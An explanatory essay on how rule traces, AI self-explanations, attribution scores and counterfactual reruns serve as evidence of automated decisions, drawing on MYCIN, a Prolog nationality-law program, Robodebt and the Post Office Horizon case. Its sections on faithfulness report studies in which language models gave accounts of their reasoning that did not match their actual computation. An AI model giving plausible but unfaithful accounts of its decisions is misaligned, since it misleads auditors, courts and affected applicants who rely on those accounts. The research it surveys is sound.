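# Rule traces, model self-explanations and attribution scores as evidence of why an AI system acted

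## Three kinds of record and the people who ask for them

Banks, benefit offices and insurers use software to make decisions about people. When somebody questions one of those decisions, an auditor, a judge or an investigator has to establish why the system acted as it did, and three kinds of record can help. A rule trace comes from a rule engine, which is software that makes decisions by applying written if-then rules to recorded facts. The trace is the engine's own record, in order, of the facts it read, the rules it applied and the conclusions it drew. A self-explanation is a model's own account, in words, of why it gave an answer or took an action. An attribution score is a number, computed after the decision, for how much an input contributed to the output.

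An invented loan refusal makes the differences easier to see. The applicant has a debt ratio of 0.45, meaning that 45% of her monthly income goes on repaying debts, and she has been in her job for 10 months. The lender refuses her. If it uses a rule engine, the trace might look like this:

```
Facts read: debt ratio 0.45; months in job 10
Rule 1, refuse if debt ratio is above 0.40: applied
Rule 2, refuse if months in job are below 12: applied. Decision: refuse
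```

Suppose the lender uses a large language model instead (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text), and a loan officer asks it for its reasons after the refusal. It might write:

> I declined this application mainly because a debt ratio of 0.45 leaves little room for new repayments. The short time in the current job added to the risk.

Or the lender might use a statistical model that learned from past loans to score each applicant between 0 and 1, with approval from 0.50 upwards. A separate program can then divide the gap between the average score and hers among the inputs:

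```
Average score 0.70; this applicant 0.34
Debt ratio −0.24; months in job −0.15; all other inputs +0.03
```

All three systems can also keep an execution log, a record of what a system did (calls, commands, data changes), without its reasons:

```
14:02:07 credit file fetched
14:02:09 decision model v3.2 called; output "refuse"
14:02:10 status changed to REFUSED; letter sent
```

The loan officer can use this log to prove that the refusal happened, when it happened, and which version of the software was running. The log doesn't include the debt ratio or the 10 months, and even a fuller log that stored both as inputs would not connect them to the refusal.

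### How each record comes about

Readers can't reliably tell what kind of record they have from its wording, so to judge its worth they need to know what produced it. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) gives the example of a refused loan applicant who asks for reasons and receives a fluent answer citing a credit score of 580, an income of $28,000 and existing debt. The answer reads like a self-explanation, but a language model wrote it from attribution scores (−0.35, −0.25 and −0.15). It also omits the one listed input that helped the applicant, length of employment (+0.10).

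The engine writes the rule trace as it makes the decision, adding the line for Rule 1 when it applies Rule 1. This is the best reason to believe a trace, but the trace still needs checking. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn that somebody has to verify the claim that a system is "inherently interpretable". They had neural networks in mind, but the warning also applies to rule engines, where a programmer can put the logging statement in the wrong place. A lender might also set its engine to stop at the first refusal. The trace would then be accurate but end at Rule 1, so the applicant would never learn about the 12 months.

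A self-explanation is text that a model writes about itself. The model generates it the same way it generates any other text, so it isn't guaranteed to match the computation behind the earlier decision.

Attribution scores come from a second procedure, which the lender can run without modifying or retraining the model. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sorts the methods into families. Some delete, mask or replace one input at a time and measure how much the output changes. Others fit a simple model that imitates the original on cases close to the one being explained, or average an input's contribution over many combinations of inputs (the Shapley approach). These methods need only the model's inputs and outputs, while gradient methods also need access to its internals. Scoring can require many runs of the model. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues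 (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, report about 440 model calls per loan application to score 21 inputs.

### Reasoning before the answer, reasons after it

A language model can write about its reasons before or after it decides. Chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. In the loan case, it might note the ratio of 0.45, then the 10 months, then conclude that two weaknesses are too many, all before it writes "refuse". The model generates its decision with that text as part of its input, so the text can influence the decision. The model wrote the account that the loan officer requested after the decision, so that account could not have influenced it.

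*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a model's later account of its reasoning didn't match its internal computation. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition features with something like a lookup table, including a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. The paper classes this as a failure of chain of thought, but the model gave the description on request, after doing the sum, so the case is better evidence about later accounts.

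A model can also settle on an answer before it writes any chain of thought. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls this a pre-committed answer. If researchers steer such a model towards a wrong answer, they expect its reasoning to contain either false premises that support the answer or true premises from which it does not follow. Reasoning written before the final answer can affect it, but an investigator has to test whether it did in a given case.

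### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the decision, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg complained that researchers kept confusing the two. The language model's answer to the loan officer is plausible, but nobody can tell by reading it whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because a person who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and would not need one.

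Jacovi and Goldberg are just as wary of evidence that explanations help people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users do better at their task because they trust the answers with the nicer highlights, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides. Sun treats this kind of benefit as a separate quality, utility. An explanation used as evidence is dangerous when it is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the attached explanation, and believes that the model reasoned this way.

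AlMarri and colleagues had three small open language models estimate the chance of repayment for loans from LendingClub, an American lending platform. The explanations from all three models described a higher debt-to-income ratio as lowering that chance. But for one model, Google's Gemma-2-9B, the attribution scores showed more debt raising the estimate when the ratio was high. Members of the same group extended the comparison to three financial tasks and four small models in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025). When the models also gave a rationale, the stated direction of an input's effect matched the attribution scores for 57% of inputs with the best model and 29% with the worst, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

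These numbers are weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than they look. The researchers asked the models what effect an input would have on the task. A model can answer that correctly about loans in general even if it handles high debt wrongly in its own estimates. The attribution scores are also estimates, based on 250 sampled cases per dataset, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier. A mismatch is grounds for a lender to investigate before it sends the model's reasons to an applicant.

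Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into four conditions, written for chain of thought but applicable to any account in words. Each stated step must affect the decision. If somebody replaces "the debt ratio is high" with its opposite and the model still refuses, that step had no effect. The decision must also depend on the stated reasoning, not on something the reasoning conceals. The account must be complete, so if the applicant's postcode weighed heavily, it has to appear. The fourth condition is soundness by standards such as logic or law. They concede that a model can itself reason badly, but still list soundness among conditions that are jointly necessary. Soundness is better left out when the account is used as evidence, because a trace that accurately reports an unlawful rule is useful to the applicant's lawyer.

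An explanation of a complex model cannot be perfectly faithful, because it simplifies the computation and so loses information. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular model and kind of case. The degree of faithfulness can also change when a model is retrained. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, retrained a model that classifies human rights judgments, adding a penalty intended to reduce bias. Accuracy and measured fairness stayed the same, but in all five training runs the highest-scored words became worse at reproducing the model's prediction on their own, which is a standard measure of faithfulness. A faithfulness check on one version of a model is therefore weak evidence about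 later versions.

### The counterfactual test

A counterfactual test changes one input and reruns the system to see whether the decision changes, so it doesn't rely on anyone's account of the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people explanations of this form, for example that they were refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it with £45,000. Such an explanation describes how the decision depends on facts outside the system without describing its internal logic, so the test works on a rule engine, a language model or a statistical model.

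The simplest version of this test, changing one input at a time, fails on the invented refusal because two rules each justify it. If a tester lowers the debt ratio to 0.35 and reruns the rule engine, it still refuses because of the 10 months. If she restores the ratio and raises the months to 14, it refuses because of the debt. A careless tester would conclude that neither input mattered, though either was enough to cause a refusal. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), which covers explanations of requests denied by a rule system, makes the general point that when the reasons for a denial are independent, fixing one of them doesn't change the outcome, and no single factor counts as necessary. An explanation can then be faithful to the rules but useless to the applicant. If the lender tells her only about the debt, she may spend a few months paying it down and be refused again. The remedy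 is to change inputs in combination, which Wachter and colleagues allow for. The check for idle steps also misses these causes, because reversing either line of the trace alone leaves the refusal in place.

Attribution scores do not replace the rerun. Adding the 0.24 for debt back to the applicant's 0.34 gives 0.58, well above the lender's threshold, but that is arithmetic on a summary of the model's behaviour. The lender has to run the model to find out what it would do with a ratio of 0.35.

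Rerunning also requires the system as it was when it acted. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) ask developers to record the exact model and system version, the random seeds and the temperature, which controls how random a language model's output is. When the output is partly random, one rerun proves little, so the tester has to compare how often the model refuses with and without the change.

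### Four questions inside "why"

In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) expect an explanation to answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why similar cases came out differently. They also list grounds for suspicion, including bad inputs, inexplicable outcomes and distrust of the decision-maker's integrity. To compare records, it helps to divide these concerns slightly differently, into four questions.

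To find out what happened, the natural place to look is the execution log, which records the sequence of events. This matters most with AI agents, language models that carry out tasks using tools such as browsers and databases. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, built a program that reconstructs what an agent did from its log of actions, tool calls, outputs and timestamps. The program splits the goal into requirements and checks, for each, whether the agent's next action treats it as settled and whether anything in the log supports that. If a loan agent sent the refusal without opening the employment record, the program could flag the gap but could not explain why the agent skipped the step. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of system events also miss breakdowns in delegation and human oversight,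 such as a loan officer who confirms refusals without reading them.

The trace, the self-explanation and the attribution scores each offer the refused applicant an account of which inputs made the difference, and the counterfactual test can check all three.

*Was the rule or the model sound?* The engine may have applied the 12-month rule correctly, but the rule itself may predict default poorly or be unlawful. No record of a single decision can settle that. Answering it requires evidence from outside the file, such as repayment histories, the text of the law, or the treatment of comparable applicants.

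A record may be unreliable because somebody edited it or because it was incomplete from the start. *Auditable Agents* (2026) makes evidence integrity one of five dimensions of auditability and reports that checking an agent's actions before they run, with tamper-evident records, adds a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log an agent's reasoning text along with its inputs and tool calls. A tamper-evident log proves that the model wrote the text, but not that the text faithfully reflects why the model acted. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty, though they still recommend that developers keep the text for investigators.

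### Three readers

An auditor tests whether a process works, and so needs more than the company's word. The PCAOB, the board that oversees company auditors in the United States, lists reperformance (independently repeating a procedure to see whether it gives the same result) in its standard *AS 1105*, which also states that asking staff is not enough on its own to show that a control is effective. A court settles one person's dispute, and in many American civil cases, according to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, the plaintiff must present evidence of a wrong decision before the defendant has to offer an innocent explanation. An incident reviewer looks for causes to prevent a repeat, much like the air accident investigators in Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, who leave blame and liability to others.

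## MYCIN and the British Nationality Act program: how a rule trace is made

A rule engine consists mainly of a knowledge base, which holds the rules and facts, and an inference engine, the program that applies the rules to the facts. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe's 1984 book about an early medical rule engine, describes this division. The division is useful for evidence because people can read the rules in one place, without having to extract them from the program that runs them.

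Suppose the lender from the invented refusal replaces its two rules with these three:

```
R1: if the debt ratio is above 0.43, conclude "high debt"
R2: if months in job are below 12, conclude "short tenure"
R3: if "high debt" and "short tenure", conclude "refuse"
```

The applicant still has a debt ratio of 0.45 and 10 months in her job. In forward chaining, the engine starts from those facts. R1 applies to 0.45, so the engine adds "high debt" to the facts. R2 adds "short tenure". R3 can now apply, and the engine concludes "refuse".

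A backward-chaining engine starts with the goal of determining whether to refuse. Only R3 can conclude that, so the engine checks R3's conditions. To establish high debt, it goes to R1 and then to the debt ratio, and it establishes short tenure in the same way. Forward and backward chaining reach the same decision, but their traces may differ. If her debt ratio were 0.30, a backward-chaining engine could stop at R3's first condition and never check her 10 months of tenure, while a forward-chaining engine would still record "short tenure".

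This is the trace from the forward run:

```
Rule set: version 7
Facts read: debt ratio 0.45; months in job 10
1. R1: 0.45 is above 0.43. Concluded "high debt"
2. R2: 10 is below 12. Concluded "short tenure"
3. R3: both conditions hold. Concluded "refuse"
```

To replay it, a reviewer loads version 7, enters the two facts, runs the engine and compares the new trace with the old one line by line. The reviewer can also change a fact: if the debt ratio is 0.40, R1 doesn't apply, R3 is missing a condition, and the engine no longer produces a refusal. It also produces no refusal if the debt ratio stays at 0.45 and the months rise to 14. Under the lender's old rules, neither change alone would have prevented the refusal.

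When several rules could apply, the engine needs a way to choose between them. For example, a fourth rule might approve anyone who has banked with the lender for ten years. If the applicant qualifies, that rule conflicts with R3, and the result depends on whether the engine picks the first rule in the list, the most specific one or the one with the highest priority. A trace that lists only the chosen rule would not show why the engine chose it over the other.

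### MYCIN's WHY and HOW

A group at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections and antibiotics. It mostly used backward chaining. *Details of the Consultation System*, another chapter of the 1984 book, explains that each consultation began with a single "goal rule": if the patient has an organism that needs treatment, and the program has checked whether there might be others, list the possible drugs and choose the best.

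To check the first condition, MYCIN needed other rules, which had conditions of their own. A procedure called MONITOR went through a rule's conditions in order. When a fact was missing, MONITOR called another procedure, FINDOUT, which either worked the fact out from further rules or asked the doctor. MYCIN therefore asked most of its questions to check the conditions of a particular rule, and it could explain a question by printing that rule.

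While it ran, MYCIN built a "history tree" of its goals, recording which rules it had tried for each goal, whether they succeeded and, if not, why they failed. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes part of a real consultation. Question 15 was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the user typed WHY. MYCIN replied that the answer would help determine the category of the organism, and printed Rule 037. It first listed the conditions it had already established: the organism was gram-negative (a result from a staining test), rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). The condition still open was that the patient had not caught the infection in hospital. If that was true, there was "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belonged to the enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

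When the user typed WHY again, MYCIN moved up one goal and reported that it needed the category to identify the organism, using Rule 003. The HOW command moved down the chain of reasoning. When the user asked how MYCIN had established that the organism was facultative, it cited Rule 027. For the staining result, it printed "You said so" and the question number, 11.

That last reply shows the limit of any rule trace. The trace can show how the engine used a fact that somebody typed in, but not whether the fact is true. If the employer's file lists 10 months and the applicant has really worked there for 14, the trace will accurately show a refusal based on 10. The same limit applies if a language model read the number from a payslip.

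MYCIN generated its English explanations from the rules themselves. The programmers composed every rule from a library of 60 basic functions, each with a template for turning it into words, so changing a rule also changed its explanation. To answer questions such as why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus, Scott and colleagues wrote separate routines with built-in assumptions about how the inference engine worked. In their example, the routine reports that MYCIN never tried Rule 033 because it had already recorded the organism as a rod and the rule required a round one. If a programmer changed the engine without updating the routine, answers like this could become wrong even though the printed rules were still accurate.

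### When "not proved" becomes "false"

Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, turned a law into rules. The British Nationality Act 1981 defines who is a British citizen. In two months in 1983 Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of its 73 pages without expert legal help. The complete version had about 500 rules. The group wrote them for Prolog, a programming language whose statements have one conclusion and any number of conditions. Their first attempt at section 1(1) amounts to this:

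```
A person is a British citizen if
  the person's place of birth is the UK, and
  the date of birth is 1 January 1983 or later, and
  on that date a parent was a citizen or had settled in the UK
```

Prolog chains backwards and tries rules in the order the programmer wrote them. In the published example, a user asks whether Peter, born on 3 May 1983, was a citizen on 16 January 1984. When the program asks for his father's name, the user types "why" and gets the chain of rules leading from fatherhood to citizenship. After more questions, the program confirms that Peter was a citizen under section 1(1). The user then types "how" and gets the rule behind the answer, with a list of the conditions the program could show.

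One item on that list is that Peter had not ceased to be a citizen. Prolog handles such negative conditions by "negation as failure", which accepts "not Q" when every way of proving Q has failed. This is safe only under the closed-world assumption that anything not known to be true is false. The assumption often suits legal exceptions, since nobody wants to disprove every possible exception one by one. The user had told the program that Peter had never renounced his citizenship or lost it under section 40, but the line in the explanation would look the same if the program had merely found no record of either.

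The assumption failed badly on abandoned babies. Under section 1(2), a newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". The obvious translation has two negatives: the baby is a citizen if it is *not* the case that the baby was *not* born to a qualifying parent. Suppose nobody knows who the parents are and Prolog treats both negatives as failure to prove:

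1. The program can't prove that the baby has a qualifying parent.
2. It therefore accepts that the baby was not born to one.
3. The condition for citizenship fails, so the program does not conclude that the baby is a citizen.

This is the opposite of the act's intended result. Sergot and colleagues fixed it by requiring positive evidence for the inner negative, so the program had to identify both parents and establish that neither qualified. It asked the user for the facts about their status. They called this "not entirely satisfactory", though good enough for most practical purposes. They also noticed that if somebody later identified the parents and neither qualified, the program would have to withdraw the baby's citizenship, which the act does not provide for.

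MYCIN treated missing information differently. A MYCIN rule could have an "otherwise" conclusion, such as that the patient needed no treatment, which the program drew only if it had established that the rule's conditions were false. If the doctor answered UNKNOWN and this left the conditions undecided, MYCIN ignored the rule.

The lender has to make the same choice, because none of its three rules concludes "approve". If the employer never confirms when the applicant started, R2 can't apply and the engine can't conclude "refuse". A lender that approves everybody it has no ground to refuse would then give her the loan. If the lender rewrote its rules to require proof of at least 12 months in the job, the same missing record would get her refused. A trace should therefore distinguish "no start date on file" from "10 months".

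A trace can also make a programmer's decision look like the law. The act treats abandoned babies as if they met the conditions of section 1(1), which suggests that they become citizens at birth. Since nobody is likely to know the exact time of birth, Sergot and colleagues used the date the baby was found. Their program would still attach "section 1.2" to that date. They disclosed this approximation, but someone who saw only the trace would have no reason to suspect it.

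### What an exact replay needs

A trace is faithful by construction if the engine writes each line as it applies the rule and the record includes everything that could change the result. These items are the version of the rule set, the inputs, the order of evaluation and the results of any outside calls. An outside call is a request made during the decision for information from another system, such as a credit agency's database or the computer's clock.

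A replay can give a different result if the rules, the inputs or the order in which the engine applies the rules has changed. If the lender has since raised the threshold in R1 to 0.46, a reviewer who uses today's rules will get no refusal. The reviewer also needs the input values the engine read, because somebody may have corrected the customer file afterwards. The order matters when rules can conflict, and it may depend on the engine version as well as the rules.

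Outside calls are easy to overlook. Suppose the lender's engine stores the applicant's start date and works out her months in the job from today's date. A reviewer who reruns the case three months later will get 13 months and no refusal, even though nobody made a mistake. The nationality program avoided this problem in Peter's case because the user included the date in the question.

With all four fixed, an ordinary rule engine should produce the same trace every time. A mismatch means the record is incomplete, somebody altered it, or the reviewer has not rebuilt the original system. A match is good but not conclusive evidence, because a misplaced logging statement will print the same wrong line both times. Some steps are therefore worth checking by hand, which for R1 only means comparing 0.45 with 0.43.

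Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* documents what one current engine keeps. Companies use Open Policy Agent (OPA) to apply written policies to requests, and the sample log entry concerns a request to read the page "/salary/bob". Each entry includes an identifier, a time and the result. OPA's log covers the four conditions unevenly:

| Needed for replay | What the log can hold | What may be missing |
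|---|---|---|
| Rule-set version | Revision number of the policy bundle | The rules themselves, which the company must archive |
| Inputs | The input data sent with the request | Fields that the company chose to erase or overwrite, though the log lists which ones |
| Order of evaluation | Identifiers of the rules that succeeded, if their authors gave them any | Rules that failed, and the conclusions drawn along the way |
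| Outside calls | What the engine sent and what it got back | All of this, if the entry is too big to upload |

The entry for the loan refusal could contain 0.45, 10, "refuse" and the identifiers R1, R2 and R3. That is more than an execution log contains but less than the trace printed above, because nothing in the entry connects 0.45 to "high debt". A company can also set OPA to leave certain kinds of decision out of the log or to drop entries that exceed a rate limit, so a missing entry doesn't prove that no decision took place.

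OPA can produce a fuller record called a "query explanation", which shows the exact expressions that the engine evaluated, according to Open Policy Agent's *Tracing*. The caller has to request it, and *package types*, a reference page for OPA's code, lists the settings as off, full, notes, fails and debug. A company that didn't request an explanation at the time may still be able to get one by rerunning the decision, if it kept the rules, the inputs and the results of outside calls. Styra's *Preview API*, the documentation for a commercial product related to OPA, describes how to supply saved results so that the rerun uses them instead of making new calls. I expect most gaps in these records to come from companies choosing not to keep information.

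### The reasons behind the rules

An applicant can't learn from even a perfect replay why the lender cares about 12 months in a job. MYCIN's developers ran into this problem when they tried to teach with it. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, Clancey describes building GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. He was surprised by how little the explanations helped them. MYCIN could answer WHY only by naming the rule that needed a fact and the goal that rule served.

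His best-known example is the rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. The drug builds up in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, which people don't want for their children. The rule doesn't include these reasons, so a student who asked MYCIN about it would get back only the age limit and the prohibition.

Clancey found that other parts of the rules also obscured the reasons behind them. One rule required that the patient be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition was there only to spare the doctor a pointless question, since the people who wrote the rule assumed that children aren't alcoholics. MYCIN tried rules by number, so the order of its questions often came from the order in which people had entered the rules, though it could look like a diagnostic strategy. Figures like the 0.8 in Rule 037 could also be misleading, because in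 rules about causes they generally combined the probability of a diagnosis with how important it was to consider it when choosing treatment.

When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they followed, the physicians often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively. So the reasons weren't missing only because nobody had written them down, and reasons supplied later are hard to trust as evidence. Clancey mentions that medical students learned to link low glucose in spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose. Research has discredited that explanation, but it still helps students remember the rule. A lender could likewise give a sensible reason for its 12-month rule that had nothing to do with why somebody wrote it.

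*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) proposed recording the reasons for a program's steps while creating the program. Swartout worked on a system that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. When a user asked why the old version had asked for the patient's calcium level, it replied that it was trying to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking the one due to calcium. This was accurate but gave no medical reason for checking calcium. Swartout compared such programs to a cook who can follow a cake recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

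In XPLAIN, a second program writes the adviser. It starts from the goal "administer digitalis" and breaks it into smaller goals until it reaches basic operations. One collection of knowledge supplies medical facts, for example that high calcium and digitalis both make parts of the heart more likely to take over its pacemaking. Another supplies general methods, such as giving less of a drug when the patient has a condition that makes its dangerous effects more likely. XPLAIN keeps the whole tree of goals and uses it to answer questions. Its answer to a question about potassium was that low potassium and digitalis can both lead to a dangerous heart rhythm, so the new version of the adviser reduces the dose when potassium is low.

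These reasons are better evidence than reasons added later, because XPLAIN used them to write the code. The method is much less helpful when a lender's rules already exist and the people who wrote them have left. Its explanations also go no deeper than what the developers entered. When XPLAIN needed a numerical weight, it prompted the developer for one. A lender that built its engine this way could show that R1 exists because heavy debts make default more likely, but the file might still contain no reason for choosing 0.43.

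## Robodebt and Horizon: how deterministic records fail

A deterministic system gives the same output whenever it gets the same inputs, so a reviewer can replay its decisions exactly. If the system is wrong, the replay will repeat the error. Robodebt, an Australian government scheme, raised false welfare debts against hundreds of thousands of people. In Britain, the Post Office used faulty figures from Horizon, its accounting system, to prosecute people who ran its branches.

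### Income averaging

Australian welfare payments depend on how much a person earns each fortnight, and recipients reported those earnings themselves. From about July 2015, the Department of Human Services checked their reports against income figures from the tax office. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), a Federal Court judgment, describes the method. In a step called income averaging, the software spread the tax-office figure evenly over a period (26 fortnights for a full year). It then compared the result with what the person had reported. If the two figures differed, the person had to explain why. If they didn't send enough information, the department decided that they owed money.

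Suppose a student earns A$13,000 between July and December, at A$1,000 a fortnight. She then stops work, claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the tax year, and truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. To keep the sums simple, assume that she loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar she earns above A$100 in a fortnight. A perfect trace of her case might look like this:

```
Facts read: tax-office income for the year A$13,000; income reported while on benefits A$0
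1. Spread over 26 fortnights: A$500 each
2. Compared with reports: A$500 undeclared in each of 13 benefit fortnights
3. Benefit reduced by half of the income above A$100: A$200 per fortnight
4. Concluded: overpaid A$2,600
```

The arithmetic is right, and a replay would produce A$2,600 every time, but the student owes nothing. The error is in step 1, because she never earned A$500 in any fortnight.

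The same rule gives the right answer for somebody who earns A$500 every fortnight all year. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the scheme for the later public inquiry, wrote in The Conversation that averaging effectively assumed stable earnings throughout the year. That assumption is a poor fit for people with irregular hours and for students, whose academic year doesn't coincide with the tax year. Whiteford told ANU Reporter that he had warned about the problem in 2017 and had thought at the time that "they can't possibly have done that".

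A counterfactual test would have helped. If a tester moves the student's job into the months when she was on benefits, her true entitlement falls sharply, but the software's income figure stays at A$500 a fortnight because it doesn't depend on when she earned the money. The tester would still need to know that the timing matters legally.

The trace helps only because it includes the averaging step. If a separate program had done the division and passed the result to the rule engine, the trace would have listed A$500 under "facts read", and a reader would have had no reason to suspect the figure was an estimate.

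### Evidence that the debts were unlawful

Even the full trace could not have shown that the debt was unlawful. The evidence for that was in government memos, and Beach quotes the inquiry's account of them. In late 2014, lawyers inside the Department of Social Services stressed that the statutory formulas required actual fortnightly income, and worried that averaging might not comply with the law. In February 2015, ministers received a briefing saying that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change.

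The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, rejected averaging as a basis for debts in numerous cases, but the government kept using it until November 2019. By then it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government took some of this money directly from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts, so the recoveries don't show that people accepted the debts.

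One recipient, Deanna Amato, challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and in November 2019 the government conceded that it was not valid. Other recipients had just started a class action, which they settled in 2021 for A$112 million. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, the government also agreed not to pursue invalid debts and consented to declarations that some of its decisions were not validly made.

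The inquiry, a Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. Albanese's government statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the Commission's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government had to give the Commission more than 958,000 documents, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The Standard reported that one of the Commission's 57 recommendations was for a body with the power to monitor automated decisions.

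The lawyers in the class action had never received many of the documents the Commission made public. These documents supported a new and more serious claim, misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. Two members of the class tried to reopen the 2021 settlement. In 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, including up to A$475 million in compensation, and Justice Jonathan Beach approved the deal on 23 June 2026. He did not have to decide whether any official had committed misfeasance. SBS reported that about 125,000 people had registered to claim. The New Daily (2026) put the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

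The debt calculations were the same at both settlements. The main new evidence was about what officials had known, which no trace of a debt calculation could have shown.

### Horizon's shortfalls

Horizon was accounting software, run by Fujitsu, that recorded sales, payments and cash movements in Post Office branches from about 2000. It was neither AI nor a rule engine for making decisions, but it is relevant as evidence because it was deterministic and courts convicted people on its records.

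Subpostmasters, who ran the branches, counted their cash and compared it with the amount Horizon calculated they should have. If there was a shortfall, the Post Office demanded that they make up the difference, and it prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. Horizon's record was closer to an execution log than to a rule trace. It listed transactions, but no entry recorded anybody taking money. Prosecutors inferred theft from the shortfall, which relied on Horizon's total being correct.

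A group of 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office. In December 2019, *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019) found that bugs had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts on numerous occasions, both in the original Horizon and in the online version that replaced it in 2010. The judge concluded that the original version was "not remotely robust". Its appendix, *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (Fraser, 2019), lists the bugs and the years in which branches experienced them.

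One Horizon bug is named after Dalmellington, the Scottish branch where it came to light in 2015. After a clerk accepted a delivery of cash, the screen could fail to close, and each further press of the Enter key recorded the same delivery again. Horizon recorded an £8,000 delivery there four times, so its records showed £32,000 received and the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Anyone who added up the log again would have found the same shortfall.

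Fraser also found that Fujitsu staff could remotely insert, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. In the original version of Horizon, an inserted transaction could look as though the subpostmaster had entered it. The Post Office had denied for years that anybody could make such changes remotely. The finding undermined even prosecutions where nobody had altered anything, because they relied on the log being a record of what people in the branch had done.

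### "The computer is always right"

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. In the foreword to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a minister summarises the rule as "the computer is always right". Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred courts from accepting a statement produced by a computer as evidence of a fact unless somebody showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the statement. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it, and after the repeal the courts fell back on the common-law presumption.

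A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may not have been working correctly, and the prosecution then has to prove that it was. But the evidence she needs is usually inside the system, which the other side controls. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* makes this objection, which describes the subpostmasters' position well.

Fujitsu kept two kinds of record that could have been used to check the shortfalls. Its audit store held detailed data on what had happened at each counter, and the Post Office could ask for extracts. Its Known Error Log described bugs that support staff had found and how to work around them. Subpostmasters could not consult either one. The Post Office often prosecuted people without obtaining the audit data, and in the civil case it at first resisted disclosing the error log, which its lawyers called a red herring.

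Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went on trial in 2010 accused of stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more of Horizon's data, and the court let the trial go ahead although they had not received everything they asked for. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. She needed the records to show that Horizon was faulty, but it was hard to persuade a judge of that need without evidence of a fault.

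The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute.

### Reform since Horizon

Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and to exclude material that a device merely captures, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. It warned in a press release that making prosecutors prove that every computer device works could slow cases down.

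In February 2026 members of the House of Lords proposed bringing section 69 back. That may not have helped the subpostmasters much, because section 69 was easy to satisfy. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working. A Post Office manager might have given similar evidence about Horizon in good faith.

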